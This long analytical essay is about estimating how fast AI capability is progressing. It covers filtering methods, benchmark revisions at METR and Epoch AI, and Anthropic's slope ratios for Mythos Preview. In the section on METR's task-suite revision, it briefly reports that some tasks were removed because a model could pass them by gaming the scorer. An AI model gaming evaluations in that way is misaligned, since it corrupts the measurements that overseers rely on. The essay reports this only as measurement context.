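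A faster pace of research shows up first in models that companies are still training. Companies then run safety tests and decide whether to release the models, and they never release some of them. After a release, outsiders still have to benchmark the model. When Todd wrote about Mythos, Epoch had no official score for it. Todd extrapolated that its 50% time horizon was likely about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite was 30 hours. The analyst therefore couldn't yet use two of the most informative public series for the model that mattered most.

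A delay between the end of training and a published score adds to the filter lag, whatever the gain, without changing the error in the rate. If that delay were four months, the fast filter would register half of a doubling in the rate eight months after the first faster-built model was ready, and the slow filter thirteen months after.

The two parts of the delay have different effects on the estimate. A late evaluation does no lasting harm, because the analyst can backdate the score to the model's release. A late release can't be corrected in this way, since outsiders rarely know when a model was ready. If $d$ is the time between a model being ready and its release, the public index at time $t$ shows the capability of time $t-d$, and its slope is

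$$\text{measured rate}=\text{true rate}\times\left(1-\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}\right).$$

A constant delay before release only makes the measured rate out of date, but a changing delay also distorts it. If companies shorten the wait by three months over a year, an unchanged rate of 15 points looks like 18.8. If they lengthen it by three months, perhaps for more safety testing, it looks like 11.3. A rush of quick releases can therefore make the public data show an acceleration that did not happen inside the labs. The choice of date also matters for single models. Todd noted that six months of progress in two months would become six months in three if one used the date when Mythos became fully available, which cuts the apparent speed-up from three times to two.

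Unreleased models are a harder problem because their data may be missing indefinitely. If labs use their strongest systems internally for research and release weaker ones, the public frontier can grow steadily while the private one moves further ahead. Only the labs can supply the missing data, and they decide when to publish it.

### Remedies and what they cost

A series that moves before capability could in principle make up for all of these delays. Suppose data on research inputs gave an independent estimate of the current rate with an error of 6 points a year. Combining it with the fast filter's estimate would cut the error from 6.2 to 4.3 points, far more than adding eleven correlated benchmarks did.

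AI's share of research work is hard to convert into a rate of progress, and the available evidence on it was mostly surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers). METR had found earlier that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure nearer 1.6. Research also needs computing power, so Todd converted a factor of 1.6 into about 1.2 times faster progress, while Anthropic thought that even a factor of four would less than double the rate of progress. On the running scale, these estimates imply a current rate between 18 and 30 points a year, a range as wide as the fast filter's uncertainty.

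Harder data would help. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate two of their proposed measures from public sources: research headcount and how companies divide their computing power among uses. For that division and for capital's share of research spending, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry totals published. Such reports would be slower than a survey, so they would lose some of the lead time.

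Kahn and Rich tried the most obvious leading indicator for productivity, the stock market, and found that it made their model's estimates more volatile, even with hindsight. Adding the price of computing power to a model of AI progress could well have the same effect, because a popular coding product would raise that price, as would rapid progress in AI. Todd reported that the price had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

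The basic filter assumes that both measurement errors and changes in the rate follow a normal distribution, in which very large values almost never occur. Replacing it with a heavy-tailed distribution can make the filter respond faster or slower to a real change. If measurement errors are heavy-tailed, the filter gives less weight to readings far from the trend. With a Student's t distribution of four degrees of freedom, a reading three scale units away gets only about 40% of its usual weight. This reduces the effect of a single odd benchmark result, but also that of the first reading after a real leap.

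If changes in the rate are heavy-tailed, the filter barely moves in quiet times and responds sharply to a big shift. Changes in productivity growth appear to be heavy-tailed. French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, fitted a Kalman filter to 157 quarters of productivity data adjusted for capital and labour quality. Two of the estimated shocks to trend growth, in consecutive quarters of 1973, exceeded 2.5 standard deviations. Once French allowed for a one-time break in that year, the estimated variance of all other changes fell towards zero.

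Heavy tails help less when the change is moderate. In the fast filter, a doubling produces innovations of at most 2.1 points, while ordinary noise produces innovations of about 2.6 under the filter's model, so no single innovation is surprising. The evidence is several positive innovations in a row, which a rule that looks for outliers will miss.

An analyst can make the filter respond faster in turbulent periods by letting its variances change over time. *Following the Trend*, by Antolin-Diaz and colleagues, allows both the long-run growth rate and the size of business-cycle shocks to vary, and reports that the model detects shifts in long-run growth in a timely and reliable way on real-time data. An AI nowcast can already give each reading its own measurement error, but estimating a changing variance for the rate itself is harder. The filter raises that variance only after a run of large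 forecast errors, by which time an ordinary filter has registered much of the change. A series of 15 to 30 readings can also scarcely pin down even a constant variance.

In a regime-switching model, the rate takes one of two values instead of drifting, and the analyst calculates the probability of each. Suppose the AI rate is either 15 or 30 points a year, with a 1-in-48 chance of a switch each month, and the analyst knows the old trend line. If the readings then follow the doubled rate exactly, the probability of the fast regime is about 12% after two months, 42% after three and 94% after four. The probability-weighted average rate is then 29 points a year, compared with 23.6 for the fast filter.

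Much of that speed comes from giving the model the correct new rate in advance. Its only alternative to 15 is 30, so it can't represent a rise to 22 well. It also handles one-off jumps badly because it has no shock term for them. If the index jumps by 5 points and then continues at the old rate, the same calculation gives the fast regime a probability of 89% after only two months, a more confident mistake than either Kalman filter makes.

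French's results on productivity are mixed as well. In a model with two growth regimes, the probability of slow growth passed 50% in the first quarter of 1984 when estimated with hindsight, but only in the third quarter of 1986 when estimated from the data up to each date. This delay of two and a half years was still shorter than that of a standard trend-break test run repeatedly. The 1984 date is itself far too late, because the model attributed the weak growth to the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. A version that also allowed for fast recoveries after recessions moved the switch to 1974, but showed no return to fast growth by the end of 1999, when Kahn and Rich's multi-series model already put the probability of one close to 100%. French (2005), in *A Nonlinear Look at Trend MFP Growth and the Business Cycle*, combined the Kalman filter with regime switching and found that the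 hybrid appeared to detect turning points faster than the plain filter. However, the comparison used smoothed estimates, which draw on later data.

A regime model has to learn from past switches how often they happen and how large they are. Kahn and Rich had data going back to 1947 but could not re-estimate their parameters on shorter samples, which would contain few or no switches. AI has perhaps one candidate switch, in 2024. An analyst who uses the method for AI therefore has to assume the second rate and the chance of a switch, and should publish the probability that a switch has occurred under several assumptions. Running the regime model alongside the fast and slow filters takes little extra work, and disagreement among the three is a reasonable sign that the latest surprise may be a jump.

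## Revised data and testing in real time

The fast filter, the slow filter and the regime model all treat past readings as fixed, but AI readings get revised. On 28 January 2026, METR's figures implied that time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The next day, METR published new figures based on a changed set of tasks, which lowered that estimate to 131 days.

GDP nowcasters also work with data that are later revised. They model the revisions and test a method using only the figures available on the date of each nowcast.

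### News and noise

*Modeling Data Revisions* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2011) distinguishes two reasons why a published figure changes. The first estimate may be the best guess the early data allow, and the revision then reflects information that arrived later. Economists call this kind of revision news, and it can't be predicted from the first figure. (In central banks' update tables, the word covers any gap between a release and its forecast.) Or the first estimate may contain noise, an error unrelated to the true value, such as one from a lucky sample, which the revision removes. Noise revisions are partly predictable, because an unusually high first figure will probably come down.

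With $x$ for the truth and $y$ for the first estimate,

$$\text{news: } x=y+\nu,\ \operatorname{cov}(\nu,y)=0;\qquad \text{noise: } y=x+e,\ \operatorname{cov}(e,x)=0.$$

First estimates vary less than the truth if revisions are news, and more if they are noise. An analyst can test for noise by regressing each revision on the first estimate and checking whether the slope is clearly below zero. The analyst has to subtract the trend from the scores first, or growth in the index will dominate the regression. Suppose AI models scatter around the trend by 2 index points and first scores add an independent error of 2 points. If the later scores are accurate, the slope is −0.5, with a standard error of about 0.13 for 15 models. The analyst can therefore estimate this slope from a short AI series, but not the drift in the growth rate.

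Whether revisions are news or noise depends on how the index is built. A plain average of a new model's first few scores has noisy revisions. An estimate that pulls a new model's score towards an expected value, like the capability numbers in *The Price of Intelligence*, should have revisions closer to news, provided the expected value is sensible. Epoch AI's move to a Bayesian model for the ECI may therefore have changed the character of its revisions as well as their size.

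### Several vintages in one model

A state-space model can hold successive vintages of a figure as separate measurements of the same hidden value:

$$\begin{pmatrix}y^{(1)}_t\\ y^{(2)}_t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m_t\\ r_t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}e^{(1)}_t\\ e^{(2)}_t\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a model's first score is 156, with a standard error of 2 points, and its revised score is 152, with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent noise, the best estimate gives the first score a fifth of the weight and comes to 152.8, with a standard error of 0.9. If the revision was news, the revised score already includes all the information in the first, so the first score should get no weight and the best estimate is 152.

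Jacobs and van Norden's model includes revision errors in the latent state, which lets it handle both news and noise revisions in the same series, as well as spillovers, where revisions to consecutive periods are correlated. It drops the usual assumption that a figure becomes exactly right after a few revisions. This suits AI data, since AI scores can always be revised.

Measurements from two versions of a benchmark are rarely independent. Of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, 155 come from the old one. If the errors in a model's two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, roughly the share of tasks carried over, together they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent measurements.

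### What a new task suite did to METR's trend

METR (2026) added 73 tasks in version 1.1, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 more. The removals and most of the changes addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by gaming the scorer. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, then re-estimated the scores of 14 of the 33 previously scored models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the frontier to matter.

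| Model | Old suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

Estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so the measured rate since 2023 went up by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. The average change is only −0.06 doublings, or about 4%, so an analyst who allowed for a single constant offset between the two versions would see almost no change.

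Regressing the log of the new horizons on the log of the old ones describes the change much better. One doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one, with a standard error of 0.07. Horizons of around an hour stay the same, shorter ones shrink and longer ones grow. The regression uses only seven models, and the pattern may not hold beyond five hours.

GPT-4's horizon moved so much partly because it falls in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with human time, so a small change in measured ability moves the horizon a long way. Tracking difficulty instead of minutes would probably have made this revision smaller. METR thinks the new tasks also come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the small change in what it measures an acceptable tradeoff. The new software mattered less. On the new tasks, o3's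 horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

A second revision followed within five weeks. METR (2026) had been fitting its success curves with a penalty that made them too shallow. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it steepened the trend. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, about 0.3 doublings, or more than a month of progress.

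The next version, in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models are weaker at this kind of work than at coding, so a suite that contains more of it measures something different. This revision resembles the occasional change in what statisticians count as GDP, and is neither news nor noise.

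### Splice, re-estimate or model the version

METR's long-run trend joins the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new values for later models. Its doubling time is still 196 days, although the revision raised the estimated rate since 2023 by a quarter. The slope of a long line depends mostly on its two ends, and the drop in GPT-4's value in the middle offset the rise at the recent end. A nowcast estimates the recent rate, so a stable long-run trend is weak evidence that the nowcast is stable under revision.

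A more common way to splice is to scale the old series until it meets the new one at a model that has both scores. The result depends heavily on which model the analyst picks. Joining at GPT-5 raises all the old values by 55%, while joining at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 cuts them by 57%. The two choices differ by 1.9 doublings, or about eight months of progress, and that whole difference would appear at the join as a false jump or stall.

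Where possible, the best option is to re-estimate every model on one version, using the same rules for all of them. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47% but change doubling times by less than 10%. If METR counted failed attempts only for new models, those models would appear to gain between one and a half and two and a half months of progress from the change in rules alone.

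For models that nobody can run again, a version effect is better than a splice:

$$\log_2 h^{\text{new}}_j=a+b\,\log_2 h^{\text{old}}_j+e_j$$

The filter estimates $a$ and $b$ jointly with everything else, using the models that have both scores, so uncertainty about the conversion carries into the error of the estimated rate. Fixing $b$ at 1 gives the constant offset that fails above. When a new version changes what the scores measure, as the November one seems to, even an estimated conversion isn't enough, and the new scores should enter as a separate series with their own loading and idiosyncratic component.

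### Refits and faulty questions

Epoch AI re-estimates every model's ECI score each time it adds a benchmark, so the ECI has no versions in METR's sense. Adding a hard test can change the scores of models that never took it, because it changes the estimated difficulty of other tests those models share with newer ones.

The index's fixed scale makes these refits harder to interpret. The published index always places its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, about 20 points apart. If a refit shrinks the estimated gap between them by 10% relative to all other gaps, the index still shows 20 points and stretches every other gap by 11%. A rate of 15 points a year after GPT-5 becomes 16.7, while progress between the anchors appears unchanged. A nowcaster comparing two vintages should therefore compare slope ratios within each vintage and be wary of the apparent stability between the anchors.

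Correcting errors in a benchmark's answer key raises the estimated recent rate of progress, because it lifts the newest models most. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong on the hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3. A model that would score 50% with a correct key scores 47.5%, which lowers its index by about 1 point if this benchmark is the only evidence. A model that would score 96% scores 91%, which lowers its index by about 8 points. An analyst who knows that a test has errors can allow for this in advance, so such a revision is noise by the definition above.

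### Late data and revised data

The best-known study of real-time estimates concerns the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend, which central banks use to judge whether the economy is overheating. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, estimated the American gap with a range of standard methods, including the Hodrick–Prescott filter and models that use the Kalman filter. They made three estimates for each quarter. The real-time estimate used only the figures published by then, the quasi-real-time estimate used the latest, fully revised figures up to that quarter, and the final estimate used the revised figures for the whole period.

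Revisions to the estimated output gap were about as large as the gap itself and lasted for many quarters. The real-time estimates were badly biased around turning points, when errors do the most harm. Most of the revision came from adding later quarters to the sample rather than from corrections to earlier figures. An estimate of a trend at the end of a sample is unreliable even when every figure is correct, because it is too early to tell whether the last few quarters reflect a new trend or a temporary fluctuation. Using inflation as a second source of information did not make the estimates more reliable.

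The running example has the same weakness. Later readings alone typically change the fast filter's estimate of the rate by 5.4 points per year and the slow filter's by 1.6.

For AI, though, data revisions may matter as much as data delays. The decomposition can be tried on four models that METR scored on both suites, each ahead of the one before: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first three existed in August 2025.

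| Estimate for 2025 | Task suite | Models used | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, August 2025 | Old | Up to GPT-5 | 135 | 2.7 |
| Quasi-real-time | Version 1.1 | Up to GPT-5 | 95 | 3.8 |
| Later | Version 1.1 | Up to Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 | 3.0 |

That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported a doubling time of around 135 days for the year so far, which matches the real-time figure. Revising the data raised the estimated rate by 1.1 doublings a year, and adding one more model lowered it by 0.8. The two changes nearly cancelled by chance. A single point can greatly change a line fitted to three or four points, and each horizon has an error of about a factor of two either way. Those errors are smaller in comparisons between models because, as a researcher at METR points out, the models tend to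 pass and fail the same tasks. The table shows how to split a revision into the effect of revised data and the effect of new models, but the numbers are too rough to settle which is usually larger.

Large data revisions are likely, partly because the methods for measuring AI progress are still being developed. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human completion times, and the rest rely on estimates. If those estimates are systematically off, the apparent speed-up in 2025 would change.

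### Replaying the past

A fair test of an AI nowcast runs it as though it had existed for years.

1. **Store every vintage.** Keep the scores, their errors, the set of benchmarks and the date on which each value became public.
2. **Re-run the model as of each past date,** using only that date's vintage and re-estimating all the variances.
3. **Run simple rivals on the same data,** at least a constant-rate line and a rolling regression.
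4. **Check the intervals and the bias,** separately for quiet periods and for the months after a turning point.
5. **Repeat everything on simulated data** in which the true rate is known.

The first step is possible for time horizons because METR publishes data for both task suites in a public repository and keeps a dated log of additions and corrections. A replay can't simply use today's table. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came out in November 2025 but entered the log on 3 February 2026, so a replay for 1 January has to leave it out. A replay for 1 February has to use version 1.1 with the faulty penalty, which METR corrected only on 3 March.

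The analyst's choices are harder to replay than the data. Anyone who builds a model in late 2026 knows that reasoning models brought a jump in 2024, and will be tempted to include a shock term that fits it. The best protection is to freeze the code and the priors now and score the model only on later data, which means a long wait for results.

The table gives the calculated error in each rival's estimate of the current rate in the running example, in points a year. The readings are monthly, with an error of 2 points.

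| Method | True rate constant | Yearly drift of 2.1 points | Yearly drift of 10.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the last 36 months | 0.4 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| Line through the last 24 months | 0.7 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| Line through the last 12 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Slow filter | 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Fast filter | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

On tidy monthly data, each Kalman filter is the most accurate method in the conditions it was designed for, but only by a small margin. A 12-month rolling regression comes within 0.7 points of the fast filter, and a 24-month one is about as accurate as the slow filter. The reasons to use a Kalman filter are its error bands and how it handles gaps, unequal errors and several sources at once. The more important comparison is therefore a replay on real, messy data. If the filter can't beat a 12-month regression there, the regression is the better choice because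 it is easier to understand.

Interval coverage is simple to check, but the check needs a lot of data. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. With 20 independent forecasts, a sensible rule is to accept the intervals if at least 16 of them contain the outcome. A method whose intervals contain only 80% of outcomes would pass that test 63% of the time.

Average bias hides the errors that follow turning points. After the rate doubles from 15 to 30, the fast filter's estimate is too low by an average of 7.8 points over the next six months, and the slow filter's by 12.7. Over several years that include an equal speed-up and slowdown, these errors would cancel out. The months after a turning point should therefore be scored separately. AI progress has had few turning points to test on, and some series start only shortly before the one candidate, in 2024. Epoch AI notes that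 WeirdML V2, one of the measures it checked, has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it has little power to detect a break.

Simulated data can supply the missing turning points. The simulation should use the real release dates and the real pattern of missing scores, and try a constant rate, a doubling, a one-off jump and a slow drift. Cohen and colleagues first checked on simulated data that their signature method could match the Kalman filter, then applied it to American GDP. An AI simulation should also include the kinds of changes seen in the vintages, such as a task suite that stretches the scale by a quarter halfway through.

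Such a simulation can take realistic noise levels from METR's analysis of its human completion times. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR added extra noise of this size to its data, measured how horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to guess what noiseless data would give. The result suggests that correcting for the noise could lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The noise affects the newest models most, so it probably also makes recent growth look somewhat too fast.

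### Scoring without an official figure

A replay needs something to compare the nowcast with. Scoring it against the next release, one month ahead, hardly tests its estimate of the rate. A later release gives a better test, up to a point. In the world where the rate drifts by 10.7 points a year, the forecast of a later reading can be wrong because the nowcast had the present rate wrong, or because of something else, such as measurement error or a later change in the rate.

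| Months ahead | Miss due to a wrong present rate (points) | Miss due to everything else (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Forecasts six to nine months ahead carry the most information about the rate. But setting aside a year to initialize the model leaves only three non-overlapping six-month windows in 30 months of data.

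The outcome can also be very uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. At the forecast pace, the horizon would have grown by about 0.45 doublings since Claude Opus 4.5, but the measured growth was about 1.26. The difference of 0.8 doublings is smaller than the new measurement's standard error of about 0.93. Cotra was probably right, and had other reasons for the conclusion, but this measurement would barely have changed the forecast's score under a formal scoring rule.

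Predicting a held-out series from the others instead tests whether the common rate exists at all. The held-out series must share no tasks with the rest. Epoch's fit for the ECI currently includes METR's horizons, so the ECI can't be tested against them unless the fit leaves them out.

Out-of-sample testing also works within a single benchmark. METR compared about a dozen curves for converting success rates into time horizons by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results. The simplest curve, which gives every model the same slope, predicted best. Under the standard curve, by contrast, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fit and lengthen the horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. Excluding the public tasks instead lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes,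 almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

The third option is to wait a year and score the nowcast against the smoothed rate for the same month. This test is the closest to the question people are asking, but it is also the easiest to bias by accident. A model that assumes a constant rate hardly ever revises its estimates, so its early and later estimates will agree almost perfectly even though it misses every acceleration. The later estimate should come from a method that none of the competing models uses. A straight line fitted to the 13 months centred on the date would do, but noise in the readings alone gives it an error of 1.8 points a year, so the test can't show that a nowcast is more accurate than that.

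### The record of the GDP nowcasts

Economists have been able to check nowcasts against official figures for decades, and the nowcasts have been useful but not very accurate. In the New York Fed's replay for 2006 to 2019, the mean squared errors of 2.2 and 1.3 correspond to typical misses of about 1.5 percentage points two months before the first official figure and 1.1 points the day before. The Atlanta Fed has put the average absolute error of its final GDPNow estimates since 2011 at about 0.8 points. American growth is usually between 2% and 3% a year, so even the last estimate before a release is often too imprecise to distinguish a weak quarter from an average one.

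The two models' estimates diverged during the pandemic. The first official figure showed GDP falling at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter of 2020. GDPNow's final estimate was a fall of 32.1%, while the New York Fed's was about 14%. GDPNow adds up forecasts of the components of GDP, so it could follow consumer spending down as the monthly data came in. The New York model relied on a common factor whose normal range came from decades of ordinary recessions. The New York Fed suspended its model in September 2021 and brought back a redesigned version in 2023. The new version lets the size of shocks change over time, allows for outliers, lets long-run growth drift, and gives a probability range.

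GDPNow's last estimate of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2025 was −2.7%, but the first official figure was −0.3%. Companies had imported a great deal of gold, which counts in the trade figures that the model uses but mostly not in GDP. This change in the composition of imports made a series that had been reliable for years misleading for a single quarter. An AI benchmark can become misleading in the same way when labs start training on the kind of task it tests.

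Neither bank could have learned about these failures by replaying the preceding decade, because nothing like them had happened in it. A calm test period also makes it hard to rank methods with similar accuracy. Over 56 quarters, the standard error of a mean squared error is roughly 19% of its value, so a model that scores 1.3 can't be distinguished from one that scores 1.5 unless they make very different mistakes in the same quarters. With three separate six-month windows of AI data, the standard error is about 82% of the value.

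## What published estimates of the AI progress rate show in 2026

The best-known published estimates of the AI progress rate come from Epoch AI, Anthropic and METR. All of them compare the slope of a trend before some date with the slope after it, and none uses a Kalman filter or a common factor. The estimated speed-ups range from 1.1 to 4.3 times, and much of that range comes from how the analysts chose the date and the models.

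### The break in 2024

Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoint dates and chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
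| Rate after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared the fits on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line model scored better on both, with odds of about 13 to 1 on the more lenient and 6 to 1 on the stricter. It also scored better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. This is fairly good evidence that the rate rose, even allowing for the false alarms that come from searching over dates. The size of the rise is much less certain. The same kind of fit to METR's time horizons gave a rise of only 40%, in October 2024.

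The estimated date is probably too early. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after the interval ends. The estimate is likely early because the two lines are required to meet, so the fit cannot include a jump in the level.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI dropped this requirement and fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that forces them to meet will therefore tend to date the change in pace some months before the release of the models that brought it.

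### Why several curves fit

Faster progress can also be described by curves other than two straight lines. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. One curve had a constant rate. Two allowed an abrupt change, either at a date chosen by the fit or between non-reasoning and reasoning models. The other five bent upwards smoothly. The steepest of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

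Epoch AI tested each curve on data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to scores up to June 2024, measured the error in predicting the next six months, added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch AI suggests is unlike the conditions labs have been training for. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

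Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with one observation removed at a time (or a tenth of the data, for daily series) and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the repeats. Enough curves met this threshold that Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate.

A sudden change in the rate of progress is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration. If the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year exactly halfway through four years of data, the best-fitting quadratic would differ from the true two-line trend by at most 1.3 points, with a root mean square difference of 0.5. With 17 readings and an error of 2 points each, the data would separate the two curves by only about one standard error, even though they give quite different estimates of the present rate.

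| | Two lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start (points a year) | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Rate at the end (points a year) | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Rate one year later (points a year) | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Level one year later, compared with two lines | – | 5.7 points higher |

The most important difference between the two curves is whether they show progress still accelerating. Only later data can settle this, and some are now available. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154.0 points. Extrapolating from that score at Epoch AI's 15.5 points a year gives 162.6 by 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A quadratic like the one above would have predicted about 3 points more, roughly half the width of Fable 5's 90% interval, so this is mild evidence for the straight line. The reasoning-model frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable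 5. Up to the summer of 2026, the public frontier for the whole industry shows only one acceleration, in 2024.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

The claim of a second acceleration comes from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, which is calibrated on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic keeps only the models that beat all its earlier ones, fits a line on each side of a breakpoint model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

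A simplified calculation shows where that range comes from. Suppose the new model is $s$ points above an old trend that rises by $b$ points a year, and the breakpoint model, which is on the trend, came out $\Delta$ years earlier. A line from the breakpoint model to the new one then gives

$$\text{slope ratio}\approx1+\frac{s}{b\,\Delta}.$$

Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. These are the ratios for three plausible breakpoints, using release dates:

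| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Approximate slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

The surprise is 5.8 points in every row, and the rows differ only in how long a period the analyst spreads it over. A ratio that rests on one new model therefore mostly measures how recent the breakpoint is, and the fourfold figure is an artefact of placing the breakpoint two months back.

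The 5.8 points are also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could measure its score precisely. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. To check whether the result was routine, it refit the index at each past release date with only the data available then, which is the kind of replay a nowcast needs.

Later releases at first made the jump look like a one-off. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview card, was only about 1 point above the old trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not enter Anthropic's frontier series. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that the next release, Claude Opus 4.8, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

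In June, Anthropic released a model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5 for general use. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 (*System Card*, 2026). A series that includes only record-setting models thus leaves out three of the major models that Anthropic released between April and July, all of which would have lowered the estimated slope.

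Later system cards gave more modest figures than April's fourfold ratio. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### The Mythos surprise in the filter

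The fast filter from the running example has a slope gain of 0.1 with monthly readings, so a surprise of 5.8 points raises its estimate of the annual rate by $0.1\times5.8\times12=7.0$ points, from 13.6 to 20.6. Allowing for the two months since Opus 4.6 makes the increase 8.8 points instead of 7.0. Both results are about one and a half times the old rate, with a standard error of about 6 points a year.

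| Estimate made in April 2026 | Rate (points a year) | Ratio to the old trend | Expected gain over the next six months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest slope ratio | 58 | 4.3 | 29 |
| Lowest slope ratio | 25 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Fast filter, reading error of 2 points | 20.6 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Fast filter, reading error of 4 points | 16.1 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Slow filter | 15.1 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Old trend continues | 13.6 | 1.0 | 7 |

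The fourth row matters because Anthropic described its error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large. Doubling the measurement error cuts the filter's response by almost two-thirds. A slope ratio doesn't adjust for this error, because its line passes through the new model's score however imprecise that score is.

Opus 4.7 set no record, but it can still enter the filter. Adding it as a second reading nine days later lowers the fast filter's estimate from 20.6 to 19.1. This assumes both models are draws from the same trend, which is debatable when one is much larger than the other. A better version would give each model size its own persistent gap, as suggested earlier for companies.

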